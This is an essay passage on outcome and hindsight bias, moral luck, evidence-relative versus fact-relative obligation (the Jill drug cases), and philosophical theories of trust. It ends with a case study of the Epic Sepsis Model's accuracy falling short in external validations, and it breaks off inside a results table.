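Specialists are also affected. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was harmed. For each case, the researchers wrote a twin that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthesiologists were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent. This matters for research too, because a large American study of closed malpractice claims relied on independent reviewers to decide how far substandard care had contributed to injuries, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, an APSF newsletter report.

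### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Psychologists had already documented hindsight bias. The dissertation *I knew it all along* describes Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, in which participants read about a nineteenth-century war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told some that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and others that the war had ended in a stalemate, with or without a peace settlement. A control group read no ending. He then asked participants to set aside what they knew and judge how likely each ending had been. People who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than people who had not.

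Hindsight bias changes the probability that a critic assigns to the result, while outcome bias changes the critic's rating of the decision even when that probability is right. A critic who never heard the 8% figure and concludes after the death that the risk must have been 20% may be showing hindsight bias. A critic who accepts the 8% figure but rates the physician's decision lower because the patient died is showing outcome bias. The two can add up in real disputes, because a critic may both overestimate the risk and hold the death against the physician.

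Hindsight bias may inflate a critic's estimate of the risk, but that alone would not justify condemning this operation. Judged by years of life alone, refusing would have been better only if the risk of death exceeded one in three. A critic who has come to believe the risk was 20% should still approve of operating.

### When a death is evidence about the decision

Critics are often right to take a bad result into account. Baron and Hershey explain when by sorting information into three kinds: actor information, which only the decision-maker had at the time; judge information, which only the person judging the decision has later; and joint information, which both have. The result is judge information, so it can be evidence of the decision's quality only indirectly, by suggesting what actor information the decision-maker had.

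If a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, it's reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly, perhaps by ignoring a warning that outsiders never saw. It's even more reasonable if the people involved have a motive to hide what they knew. Baron and Hershey therefore accept that managers may sensibly judge other managers partly by results, as earlier research found they do. To test for bias, their own experiments tell participants what the decision maker knew, so that they don't have to infer it from the outcome.

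*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, would treat a bad result as evidence for whichever account of the facts made it more likely. Suppose a reviewer doesn't know what the physician saw, and thinks there is a 10% chance that he overlooked signs that put this patient's risk of death at 40% instead of 8%. A death is five times as likely if he overlooked such signs, so it raises the reviewer's suspicion from 10% to about 36%. A successful operation lowers it to about 7%. But if the reviewer knows there were no such signs, a death leaves the suspicion at zero.

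Most reviewers are somewhere between these two positions. Caplan's anaesthesiologists had only written summaries, which leave things out, so a permanent injury could have been slight evidence of a lapse that the summary didn't mention. In the experiment it wasn't, because Caplan and colleagues had switched the injuries, but a reviewer who didn't know this couldn't be sure the injury was irrelevant.

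### Hedden's defence of hindsight

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), argues that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is rational. Let H be the claim that an event happened, and ES the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the decider's evidence supported H beforehand. On one of his definitions, someone shows hindsight bias if learning H makes them more confident that the evidence strongly supported it:

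P(ES > t | H) > P(ES > t)

Here t is whatever threshold counts as strong support. He gives two reasons why a rational person could satisfy this inequality.

The event is evidence about what the decider knew. Evidence supports truths more often than falsehoods, so if a train derails, the railway's staff probably had more signs of danger than if it had not. Jurors in a study of such a case read expert testimony and an official warning about the track, but a long-serving railway employee knows a great deal that no briefing can convey. This applies Baron and Hershey's point about actor information to probabilities.

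His other reason holds even when the judge has all the decider's evidence, because people can be unsure what evidence supports. Suppose an analyst studying data on a chemical and a rare cancer can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives a person exposed to the chemical a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst has no idea which is right, so estimates the chance at 50%. If the exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst should become much more confident in the first version, raising the odds in its favour from even to 999 to 1.

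Hedden supports this with the laws of probability, which imply that if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. Most philosophers accept that learning that your evidence strongly supports H should raise your confidence in H. So learning that H is true should also raise your confidence that your evidence strongly supported it.

One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supported and would learn nothing from the result. Hedden doubts this, because even a perfect reasoner may have grounds to doubt that it is one. In an example he borrows, a reasoner proves a theorem correctly and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that makes 99% of people commit subtle logical errors without noticing. He says that imperfect reasoners should make the adjustment in any case, but concedes that they can adjust too far, or for bad reasons such as a need for closure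 or a wish to protect their self-esteem.

None of this justifies the ratings of the heart operation. Participants in Experiment 4 knew that the physician had no further relevant information, so the death could not reveal any. They also had no calculation to get wrong, since a stated risk of 8% supports the prediction of death to degree 0.08. The roulette gambles leave even less room for these defences. Hedden also defends a change in a probability, whereas outcome bias is the outcome's effect on the judgement when the probability does not change. A participant could object that 8% is an average and that this patient may have been frailer than most. Baron and Hershey allow that people may disbelieve what they are told, but say that this too leads to a biased judgement unless they have a good reason for disbelieving it.

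Some of the cases in Experiment 4 gave less precise odds. Two equally credible studies at the hospital put the risk of death at 12% and 4%, which still averages 8%. A death is three times as likely if the 12% study is right, so after the patient dies, a judge who started with equal confidence in the two should favour that study by 3 to 1 and raise the estimated risk to 10%. The next patient should hear this new information about the hospital. But the physician had only the two studies, so 8% remains the fair figure for judging what he did.

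If participants had marked the physician down because they learned about the risk from the death, they should have marked him down more in these cases than when the risk was a firm 8%. Baron and Hershey found no significant difference, though with 29 participants they could easily have missed a small one.

Hedden's argument has more force where nobody recorded the odds, as in most hospitals and most railway accidents. The LessWrong post *only fools avoid hindsight bias* makes a similar argument about people's estimates of their own earlier opinions. A commenter objected that later news can't alter the probability you gave an event last month. That's true, but your memory of that probability is uncertain, and the event can be evidence of what it was. This justification doesn't apply once someone has written the number down. Anyone who looks up FiveThirtyEight's forecast for election day in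 2016 can see that it gave Trump a 28.6% chance, so his win is no reason to think the forecast was higher.

### Quality and blame

Someone might agree that the physician decided well and still blame him for the death. Philosophers discuss this as moral luck, a topic Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in the 1970s. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), illustrate the puzzle with two equally drunk drivers. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John gets home without incident. Many philosophers report the intuition that Sally is more to blame. But people also seem to be responsible only for what they can control, and Sally had no more control than John over where the child was.

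In Nagel's example, a lorry driver runs over a child. If the driver was not at fault, he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the accident, he will blame himself for the death, although he would have thought little of the same neglect on an empty road. Nagel thinks only the negligent driver has had bad moral luck. On that view, luck can make an existing fault count for more but can't create one. A physician who correctly weighed an 8% risk resembles the driver who was not at fault, so even someone who accepts moral luck has no grounds for blaming him.

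Kneer and Machery tested whether ordinary people share the philosophers' intuition. In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version, Anna comes back to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth finds hers standing where she left him. Each of the 196 participants read only one version. Those who read about Anna judged the mother's action more wrong than those who read about Beth did, and thought she deserved more blame and considerably more punishment.

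Most of the difference disappeared when 95 other people read both stories and rated the two mothers one after the other. Of these people, 89% gave the mothers identical ratings for wrongness, 87% for blame and 96% for whether the action was permissible, but only 64% did so for punishment. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle does not arise, since on reflection few people have the intuition that creates it. This isn't enough to answer Nagel, because a survey can't show whether the minority is right. The survey is better evidence about the judgements people make in ordinary life, where they see only one ending and can't compare Anna with Beth.

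Baron and Hershey's students also saw both endings, but far apart in a long questionnaire, and they gave identical ratings in only 46% of pairs. Comparing the endings directly may be what helps. A reviewer can make that comparison by asking, "Would I have objected if the patient had lived?"

A further experiment with 566 people suggests why the ending matters when people see only one. Participants who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read the happier ending. They did not rate Anna's knowledge of the danger higher than the other group rated Beth's, but they agreed more strongly that she should have known. The drowning made the risk seem higher, which made the mother seem more negligent and increased the blame. This is hindsight bias, or possibly Hedden's rational adjustment, since nobody had told the participants how dangerous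 it was to leave the boy.

Punishment depends more directly on the outcome than blame does. The first of ten preregistered experiments in Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* concerns a farmer who houses fruit pickers beside a river. She spends the year's flood-protection money on their kitchens, and in one version a flood kills three people. Perceived risk and negligence accounted for nearly all of the flood's effect on blame, but only about a third of its effect on punishment. According to Nobes (2023), people usually assign heavy punishment for an accident only when they see both negligence and a bad outcome.

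Kneer and Skoczeń also looked for remedies. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the result, or to imagine a different ending, helped somewhat. Having an expert state what the risk had been before the outcome, which courts sometimes do, worked best. This fits the idea that the result distorts blame mainly by distorting the perceived risk.

It does not explain the heart operation. Aiyer's participants all knew the risk was 8%, but the patient's death still lowered their ratings by more than a point. They may have doubted that an average of 8% applied to this man, or taken the question about the quality of the decision to be partly about how well it turned out. Stating the odds prevents errors that come from misjudging the risk, but it doesn't correct someone who thinks a death in itself makes a decision worse.

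## A patient, a doctor and three drugs

Some philosophers think that an unforeseeable death can make a decision wrong. The hardest case for them concerns a doctor who knows that the treatment she should give is not the best one available. The case is best known from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), a paper on whether people who judge acts by their likely consequences may favour their friends and family. According to Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011), Donald Regan had described a case with the same structure in 1980.

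Smith discusses a version by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a doctor, can choose from three drugs to treat her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. A mild drug will partly cure him. Of the two strong drugs, X and Y, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she has no idea which is which. If she gives him nothing, he will be permanently incurable. In fact, X is the cure.

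| Option | Possible results and their values | Average value on Jill's evidence | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug X | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug Y | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill should give the mild drug, because X and Y each average 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25. Yet she knows that the mild drug isn't the best, since one of the strong drugs is worth 50. Unlike the physician who decided on the heart operation, she can't hope that her choice will turn out to be best, but almost everyone agrees that she should give the mild drug.

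Coleman's rule gives the same answer. Compared with the mild drug, a strong drug gains 10 if it cures John and loses 140 if it kills him, so it is worth giving only if its chance of curing him is above 140/150, or about 93%.

### The hundredth patient

Suppose instead that Jill has the mild drug and only one strong drug, which cures 99 patients in 100 and kills the other one. With the same values as before, the strong drug averages 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 100 = 48.5, so she should now prefer it to the mild drug. Few doctors would accept a 1% risk of death to improve on a partial cure for a rash, so assume John's illness is serious enough to make these values reasonable. John knows nothing about drugs and trusts Jill to choose. She gives him the strong drug, and it kills him.

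Jill relied on a drug whose record she knew, and John trusted a doctor who was competent and honest. Both had good reasons, and both assessments were correct.

This assumes that Jill had no way of finding out how John would react. Suppose one person in 100 carries a trait that makes the drug lethal, and a blood test can detect it. With the test, Jill could give the strong drug to 99 patients and the mild drug to the one with the trait, for an average of 49.9. That is 1.4 more than if she gave everyone the strong drug, so she should test if the burden on the patient is below 1.4. A doctor who skipped such a test decided badly, whether or not her patient died. The discussion below assumes that no test can detect the trait.

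### Judging by the evidence

On Zimmerman's "prospective view", people ought to choose the option with the greatest expectable value. This is an average of the possible results, weighted by how confident the person is entitled to be in each, given their evidence. The strong drug had the greatest expectable value, so Jill was right to give it, and John's death doesn't change that. In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, Zimmerman (2006) rejects the view that people ought to do what is actually best, and also the view that they ought to do what they think is best. If the second view were correct, a doctor who ignored the drugs' records and sincerely believed in a worse drug would be right to give it.

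Jackson's view is slightly different. According to Peter Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Jackson judges an act by what the agent believes about the facts, together with the real value of the results. Jill believes what her evidence supports, so Jackson and Zimmerman would both approve of what she did.

Zimmerman's main argument uses the original three-drug case. He assumes that conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would give John the mild drug. But if the only right act were the one that is actually best, she would know for certain that giving the mild drug was wrong. Zimmerman concludes that what is actually best does not determine what is right.

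Smith agrees that Jill should give the mild drug, but thinks the argument fails. Suppose Jill has also read some moral philosophy, and her evidence makes it 99.98% likely that people ought to do what is actually best. She should still give the mild drug, even though she must then think that doing so is almost certainly wrong. The same is true if the likelihood rises to 99.998%. Smith sees no reason why a conscientious person could do what is 99.998% likely to be wrong but never what is certainly wrong.

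Smith also uses the argument against Zimmerman's own view. Harry, another doctor, has a patient called Renee with a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing, prescribe treatment F or prescribe treatment G. Renee might recover whichever he chooses, but she could lose the use of a foot if he does nothing, her left hand if he prescribes F, or her right hand if he prescribes G. These worst possible results are worth −30, −110 and −160 respectively. Harry can't estimate any of the probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague has told him that doing nothing does not have the greatest expectable value.

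Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would do nothing anyway, to avoid the risk of a terrible result. Harry would then be deliberately doing what he knows is wrong on Zimmerman's view. By Zimmerman's reasoning, Zimmerman's view must be false too, and Harry's real obligation is to make the worst possible result as mild as he can. Smith calls this "a wild conclusion" and blames the argument that led to it. Zimmerman had said in his defense that he did not adopt his view to give helpful advice to people who lack information. Smith answers that nobody would need the view if people knew everything.

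Harry's case is less convincing than Jill's. In a footnote, Smith considers the suggestion that F and G have the same expectable value for Harry once his colleague has spoken. If so, both are better on average than doing nothing, and a conscientious doctor might well treat Renee. The point about 99.998% is harder to answer. But neither objection is a reason to give John anything other than the mild drug; they only make it doubtful that John's case can establish what "wrong" means.

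### Judging by the facts

Graham gives a qualified defence of objectivism, the view that only the facts about the world determine whether an act is wrong, however things look to the person acting. In his main example, Gomez is looking for her wallet and Chen is standing near the light switch. All of Chen's evidence indicates that flipping the switch will only turn on the light. In fact, it will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Many people feel that Chen would do nothing wrong by flipping it. Objectivists reply that she would act wrongly but would not be to blame.

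Graham thinks this combination is common. Someone who takes a stranger's jacket from a cloakroom because it looks identical to their own has violated the owner's rights, but nobody should be indignant if the person could not have known whose it was. He adds that Chen would deserve blame for not flipping the switch, because as far as she knows, flipping it would help Gomez and harm no one. By the same reasoning, Jill did wrong in giving John the strong drug, but she might have deserved blame for withholding it.

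The best reason to accept this odd result involves advice. Suppose a chemist who knows how John's body will react telephones Jill just before she gives him the drug and tells her not to. Jill takes this as the answer to the question she has been asking herself. She wanted to know what would happen to John, and she cared about her evidence only because it might help her find out. Zimmerman can reply that the call gives Jill new evidence, which changes what she ought to do. That explains the advice, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to treat the question as one about John.

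A common complaint against objectivism is that people can't follow an instruction to do what is actually best when they don't know what that is. Graham replies that a conscientious person can use an objective moral theory in the same way that a selfish person can use a theory of what makes a life go well. The selfish person might decide that only pleasure makes a life go well, use that theory to estimate how good each possible result would be, and then choose by an ordinary rule for decisions under uncertainty. That person has used the theory, even though it doesn't mention evidence. Every moral theory needs some reasoning to apply it, so needing a decision rule as well is not a special problem for objectivism.

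This also suggests how an objectivist could handle the three drugs. Jill can measure how far each option falls short of the best one. The mild drug falls short by 10, whichever strong drug is the cure. A strong drug has an equal chance of falling short by 0 or 150, which averages 75. A doctor who wants to do what is actually best, and knows that she might fail, should therefore give the mild drug. She will then knowingly do something wrong, which Zimmerman assumes a conscientious person would not do. But a wrong that leaves John 10 short of the best outcome is much less serious than an even chance of killing him, and it is hard to see why a conscientious person would prefer that chance.

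### Two senses of "ought"

Others think there is nothing to dispute, because "ought" has two senses. In one sense, Jill ought to give John drug X, because it would cure him. In the other, she ought to give him the mild drug, because that is the sensible choice for someone who can't tell X from Y. Both senses are useful. A well-informed friend of John's would hope that she gives him X, but would think her reckless if she did. We can also consistently say that the hundredth patient ought not to have received the strong drug, in the first sense, and that Jill ought to have given it to him, in the second.

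According to Smith, Zimmerman objects that this answer doesn't help Jill. She asked what she ought to do, and an adviser who says she ought to give X in one sense and the mild drug in another hasn't told her. Graham similarly argues that conscientious people who ask what it would be wrong to do are asking a single question, and that Zimmerman and the objectivists disagree about its answer.

The complaint is fair if the adviser leaves Jill to choose between the two senses. But an adviser could tell her that a person who still has to decide should ask what the evidence supports, and that the other sense is for people who learn the facts later. Someone investigating John's death can sensibly ask a different question from Jill's, namely what would have saved him. Harry's case also suggests that two senses may be too few, since someone with even less information than Jill might need different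 guidance from hers. Graham says that Smith and Fred Feldman favour a moral theory with two levels, one for theory and one for practice.

For anyone deciding whether to trust Jill again, the disagreement matters less than it seems to. All three views allow that she was blameless and that a conscientious doctor with her information would have chosen the same drug. Moral luck could not make her fault worse, because she was not at fault. The views disagree only about whether what she did was also wrong.

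### A false belief with good support

The case that something was defective is stronger if we look at what Jill believed. Philosophers commonly say that belief aims at truth. Timothy Williamson thinks it aims at knowledge, as Carter (2019) notes in *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust*. Williamson also holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so on his view a false belief is never justified, however much evidence supports it. A person with good evidence has an excuse, because they believed what someone careful about knowledge would have believed in their place.

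If Jill believed that the drug would cure John, her belief was false. Williamson would call it excusable but not justified. Her mistake would then be more than bad luck, because she based a decision on something she did not know.

One could object that this treats Jill too much like a doctor who never looked up the drug's record. Both believed something false, but only the careless doctor reasoned badly. Williamson can reply that only Jill has an excuse. Critics will think "excused" is too weak a word for someone who reasoned as well as anyone could, but this is partly a dispute about how to use "justified".

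Which belief Jill acted on matters more. She needed to believe only that the drug cures 99 patients in 100 and that nothing distinguished John from the others, not that it would cure him. Both of those beliefs were true, and if she knew that, Williamson has no reason to call them merely excused.

Suppose Jill did hold the simpler belief that the drug would cure John. Most philosophers deny that people can know a lottery ticket will lose just because the odds are long, even if it does lose. By the same standard, Jill would not have known that the drug would cure any particular one of her 100 patients, including the 99 it did cure. John's death would only have made this problem visible. If she was certain, she trusted the drug too much, but no more in John's case than in the others.

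### Trust as an attempt

J. Adam Carter evaluates the trusting itself, comparing it to an archer's shot. The theory takes its structure from Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge. Trusting competently requires succeeding often enough, and how often is enough depends on the activity. A competent baseball hitter may need to hit the ball safely only about 30% of the time, but someone who falls off a bicycle more than half the time can't ride one.

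Carter tests this competence only in normal conditions. Someone who is drugged, or who has been tricked into trusting, may fail without showing that they lack it. So may someone whose trustee would gain enormously from a betrayal or would need extraordinary skill to do the job. Even in normal conditions, a competent attempt can fail, just as a good basketball player sometimes misses a free throw.

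Carter calls trust apt when it succeeds through competence. Trust can also be competent and succeed without being apt. In one of his examples, Inspector Pazzi asks a museum curator, Dr Fell, to help him catch an art thief. Fell has always been trustworthy, but the thief is Fell's lover, and Fell flips a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi. The coin comes up in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi's trust was competent, but it succeeded because of the coin toss, so it was not apt.

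John seems to be in the opposite position. He had good grounds for trusting Jill and exercised ordinary judgement, but he did not get what he wanted. His trust was competent but unsuccessful, and therefore not apt. Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, says that trust is unsuccessful when a trustworthy borrower fails to repay a loan because of bad luck.

But it isn't obvious what John entrusted to Jill. If he trusted her to cure him, his trust failed, but if he trusted her to choose the most sensible treatment, it succeeded even though he died. A borrower promises a result, whereas a doctor who has explained a 1% risk of death has promised only to choose carefully. Jill's reliance on the drug failed, but if John understood the risk, his trust in her may not have. Carter's theory covers only trust in people, and he sets aside a climber's trust in a rope, but the drug can fail to do what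 Jill relied on it to do, just as a rope can.

### Judging one's own trust

Carter's second level concerns how well people judge the risks of trusting. In his example, Mr X, who has read some books about making deals and greatly overestimates his charm, gives Mrs Y some information in confidence. His judgement is reliable enough at these ordinary stakes, and she keeps the secret, so his trust is apt. But he would have trusted her just as readily with information she could have sold for a fortune with little risk of being caught. He is like a basketball player who scores from within his range but has no idea where that range ends.

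The best kind of trust, which Carter calls convictive, is apt and guided by a competent judgement that it would be apt. Carter imagines Sherlock Holmes correctly judging that he can safely rely on Mrs Hudson, then flipping a coin, out of boredom, to decide whether to do so. His trust is apt and his assessment of the risk is good, but because the assessment didn't guide his trust, it isn't convictive.

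Trustors don't have to consider every risk. A lender who expects a borrower to repay online can assume that the world's banking systems won't collapse, even if they nearly did without anyone knowing. Likewise, John could presumably assume that nobody had switched the labels at the drug factory.

This second level also helps Carter with an old problem, which is that checking on people can end our trust in them. Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. A parent who watches the babysitter through a hidden camera all evening gathers useful evidence but no longer trusts the babysitter. Carter avoids most of this problem by having trustors examine their own ability to judge people, which they can do without watching anyone. John could ask himself whether he is easily impressed by a confident manner, and he wouldn't need to suspect Jill of anything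 to do so.

Carter builds on Sosa's claim that a performance is fully desirable if and only if it is fully apt, meaning that it is apt and that a good judgement of the risk guided it to aptness. He acknowledges in a footnote that Christoph Kelp and colleagues have disputed this claim. John's case suggests one reason to doubt it as a standard for judging trustors, because only successful trust can be apt, let alone fully apt. John could have known Jill's record, the 1% risk and the limits of his own judgement, and let all of this guide him. If he was trusting her to cure him, his trust still could not have been fully apt, even though ninety-nine patients who trusted her in the same way would have met the standard.

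Carter could reply that success through skill is worth more than a skilful attempt, and a basket does score more than a good shot that bounces off the rim. But a coach deciding whom to pick would want to know how well each player shoots, and anyone assessing whether John is good at trusting people should likewise ignore his body chemistry. Sosa requires the performer to be aware only that the performance would be apt "likely enough", so John's second-level judgement could have been correct even though his trust failed.

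### Whether any of this is miscalibration

Jill's trust in the drug was calibrated if it matched what the drug could do. Objectivists may call her act wrong because of what the drug did to John, but neither that verdict nor her unsuccessful reliance on the drug makes 99% the wrong figure for it. A belief that the drug was certain to cure him would have been miscalibrated even if he had lived.

Some of Carter's other examples come closer. He says people trust badly if they are naive about other people's goodwill, or so cynical that they think others incapable of things they could easily do. These people trust more or less than they should, which is miscalibration even when nothing goes wrong. Mr X is also miscalibrated, even though Mrs Y keeps his secret, because he overestimates his ability to judge when trusting is safe. Carter also mentions people who don't appreciate how much they stand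 to lose. They may judge the other person's reliability correctly and still be wrong to rely on them, so their mistake is in how they use that judgment.

If a critic narrowed the reference class to one patient at a time, Jill would count as miscalibrated about every patient she treated. Her 99% would be far too high for John, since something in his blood meant that the drug was bound to kill him, and slightly too low for each of the other 99 patients, whom the drug was bound to cure.

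### Failure and betrayal

Suppose instead that Jill did have a test result showing that the strong drug would kill John, and gave it to him because the manufacturer was paying her. His family can now feel betrayed as well as grieve his death. Katherine Hawley thinks trust depends on commitment, which explains the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example in which a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and somebody else eats the leftovers. If the colleague brings less one day, the other person has no cause for complaint. But if they have been planning to eat together, the colleague may owe an apology.

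Jill committed herself to choosing carefully and in John's interest, but not to the drug working. In the original story she kept that commitment and John died. In this one she broke it, and she would have broken it even if the test had been wrong and the drug had cured him. So whether a doctor betrays a patient doesn't depend on whether the patient comes to harm.

How betrayed people feel is a poor guide to how far they misplaced their trust. Pamela Hieronymi imagines telling a secret to someone she fully believes to be trustworthy and to someone she has doubts about, both of whom reveal it. She thinks she is more vulnerable to betrayal by the first, because she trusted that person more. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, replies that a person could be completely certain for no good reason. Such a person might take the betrayal harder, but irrational confidence wouldn't make it a worse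 betrayal. If Carter is right, a patient who had unreasonable faith in Jill might be angrier than John's family, even though Jill had wronged both patients equally.

It is also easier to keep trusting someone while guarding against a failure than while guarding against a betrayal. Carter thinks a parent who lends a teenager a car and buys extra insurance still trusts the teenager, because the insurance only limits the damage. Arnon Keren thinks that trusting someone involves not taking precautions against their letting you down. Carter allows that this may be true of taking someone's word, since someone who looks for further evidence is no longer relying on the speaker. So Jill could keep an antidote ready without showing distrust, but if John asked a second doctor to check that she was telling him the truth, he would to that extent have stopped taking her word. This distinction partly answers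 Harvey James's complaint that Coleman's model leaves out monitoring and insurance, because insurance reduces the possible loss, whereas monitoring may replace the trust.

Finally, we learn more about a trustee from a betrayal than from bad luck. Suppose 98% of doctors are careful and lose 1% of their patients to this drug, while 2% are careless and lose 3%. If John's family knows only that he died, their confidence that Jill is careful should fall from 98% to about 94%. If they also know that she chose the drug on good evidence, it should not fall at all. Now suppose instead that 98% of doctors would never knowingly give a patient a lethal drug for money. Once John's family learns that Jill did this, they know she is not one of the 98%. John's 98% confidence in her was the best estimate available to him and was right for doctors in general, but it was much too high for Jill.

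Dr Fell's case shows that this doesn't hold for every betrayal. He had always been trustworthy, and his loyalty to Pazzi depended on a coin toss. If someone resists temptation 99 times in 100, a person who expects exactly that can be betrayed the other time and still have been right about them.

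## A hospital alert whose stated accuracy did not hold

Jill knew that her drug cured 99 patients in 100, but people who buy a prediction tool usually get its accuracy figure from the seller, and that figure may be wrong for them. This happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The software company Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes it calculates a risk score for each patient and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold. Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

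Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

### The 2021 validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

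At the threshold Michigan Medicine used, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model also added little to what clinicians already noticed, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

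Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it and that Michigan's threshold was low, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would not have caught any of the missed cases. The area under the curve would still have been 0.63, because it covers every possible threshold.

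Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's model was therefore built to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor's own suspicion could raise a patient's score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before treatment or tests.

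Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had measured how well the model's predictions matched the sepsis cases that clinicians recognised and billed for, but a hospital wants to know whether the model will find sepsis before its clinicians do.

### Three explanations for a missed patient

Suppose a hospital believes its alert flags 60% of sepsis cases. A woman with cancer develops sepsis there, but the alert never sounds. The staff take the silence as reassurance and give her antibiotics too late to save her. Here are three explanations, with invented figures.

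| Explanation | Cases flagged among all patients | Cases flagged among patients like her | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 60% | 60% | Both groups, which would match the hospital's figure |
| Wrong figure | 33% | 33% | Sepsis cases in general |
| Wrong group | 60% | 30% | Sepsis cases among patients like her |

If the miss was bad luck, the hospital's trust was calibrated, and she was one of the 40 patients in 100 it expected the alert to miss. If the figure was wrong, the hospital trusted the alert too much, even if 60% was the best estimate it could have made. If the hospital used the wrong group, its trust was right for its patients as a whole but too high for her.

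Her death hardly helps to distinguish these, because a miss is only about 1.7 times as probable if the alert flags a third of cases as it is if the alert flags 60%. A review of 30 sepsis cases would be much more informative. If the alert had flagged only ten of them, that result would be about 77 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one. Michigan Medicine had about eight sepsis cases a day during the study, so it would have collected 30 in about four days. Collecting 30 cases among patients like her would take longer, and somebody would first have to think of looking at that group.

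The real model may have had both problems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent estimates of its area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so Epic's claim was about right for some hospitals and far too high for others. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from very sick patients' other symptoms. But they compared hospitals, so their result does not prove that the model did worse for the cancer patients themselves.

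### What a hospital could have known

A hospital that adopted the model in 2018 could not have looked up an independent validation, since the Michigan researchers described theirs as the first. But Epic says that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about the model's accuracy and training. If those documents explained how Epic had defined sepsis, a hospital with a good statistician could have seen that the published figure measured something other than what the hospital needed to know. The hospital would then have had reason to doubt the published range of 0.76 to 0.83, but it still would not have known that its own figure was 0.63.

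Only a local test could do that. A hospital should run one if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, just as Jill should have used a blood test on the same condition. The hospital can run the model silently for a few weeks and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to do this, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. This would be harder for a small hospital, which would need about seven months to collect 30 sepsis cases if it saw one a week.

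How much the hospital relied on the alert also matters. A poor model wastes staff time on false alarms, but it should not cause staff to miss cases if they keep watching for sepsis as carefully as before. If they watch less carefully because they have an alert, every case it misses becomes more dangerous.

If a large hospital let its staff rely on the alert without testing it, the hospital took a risk it could easily have measured. It was at fault even if the model reached 0.83 there.

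Since 2021, hospitals have had less excuse for relying on Epic's original figures, because there has been published evidence against them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model as of August 2025. Some of them may have tested it and found that it worked for their patients, but any that still relied on Epic's figures were ignoring that evidence.

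### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. For each system, they found the score at which the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
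|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
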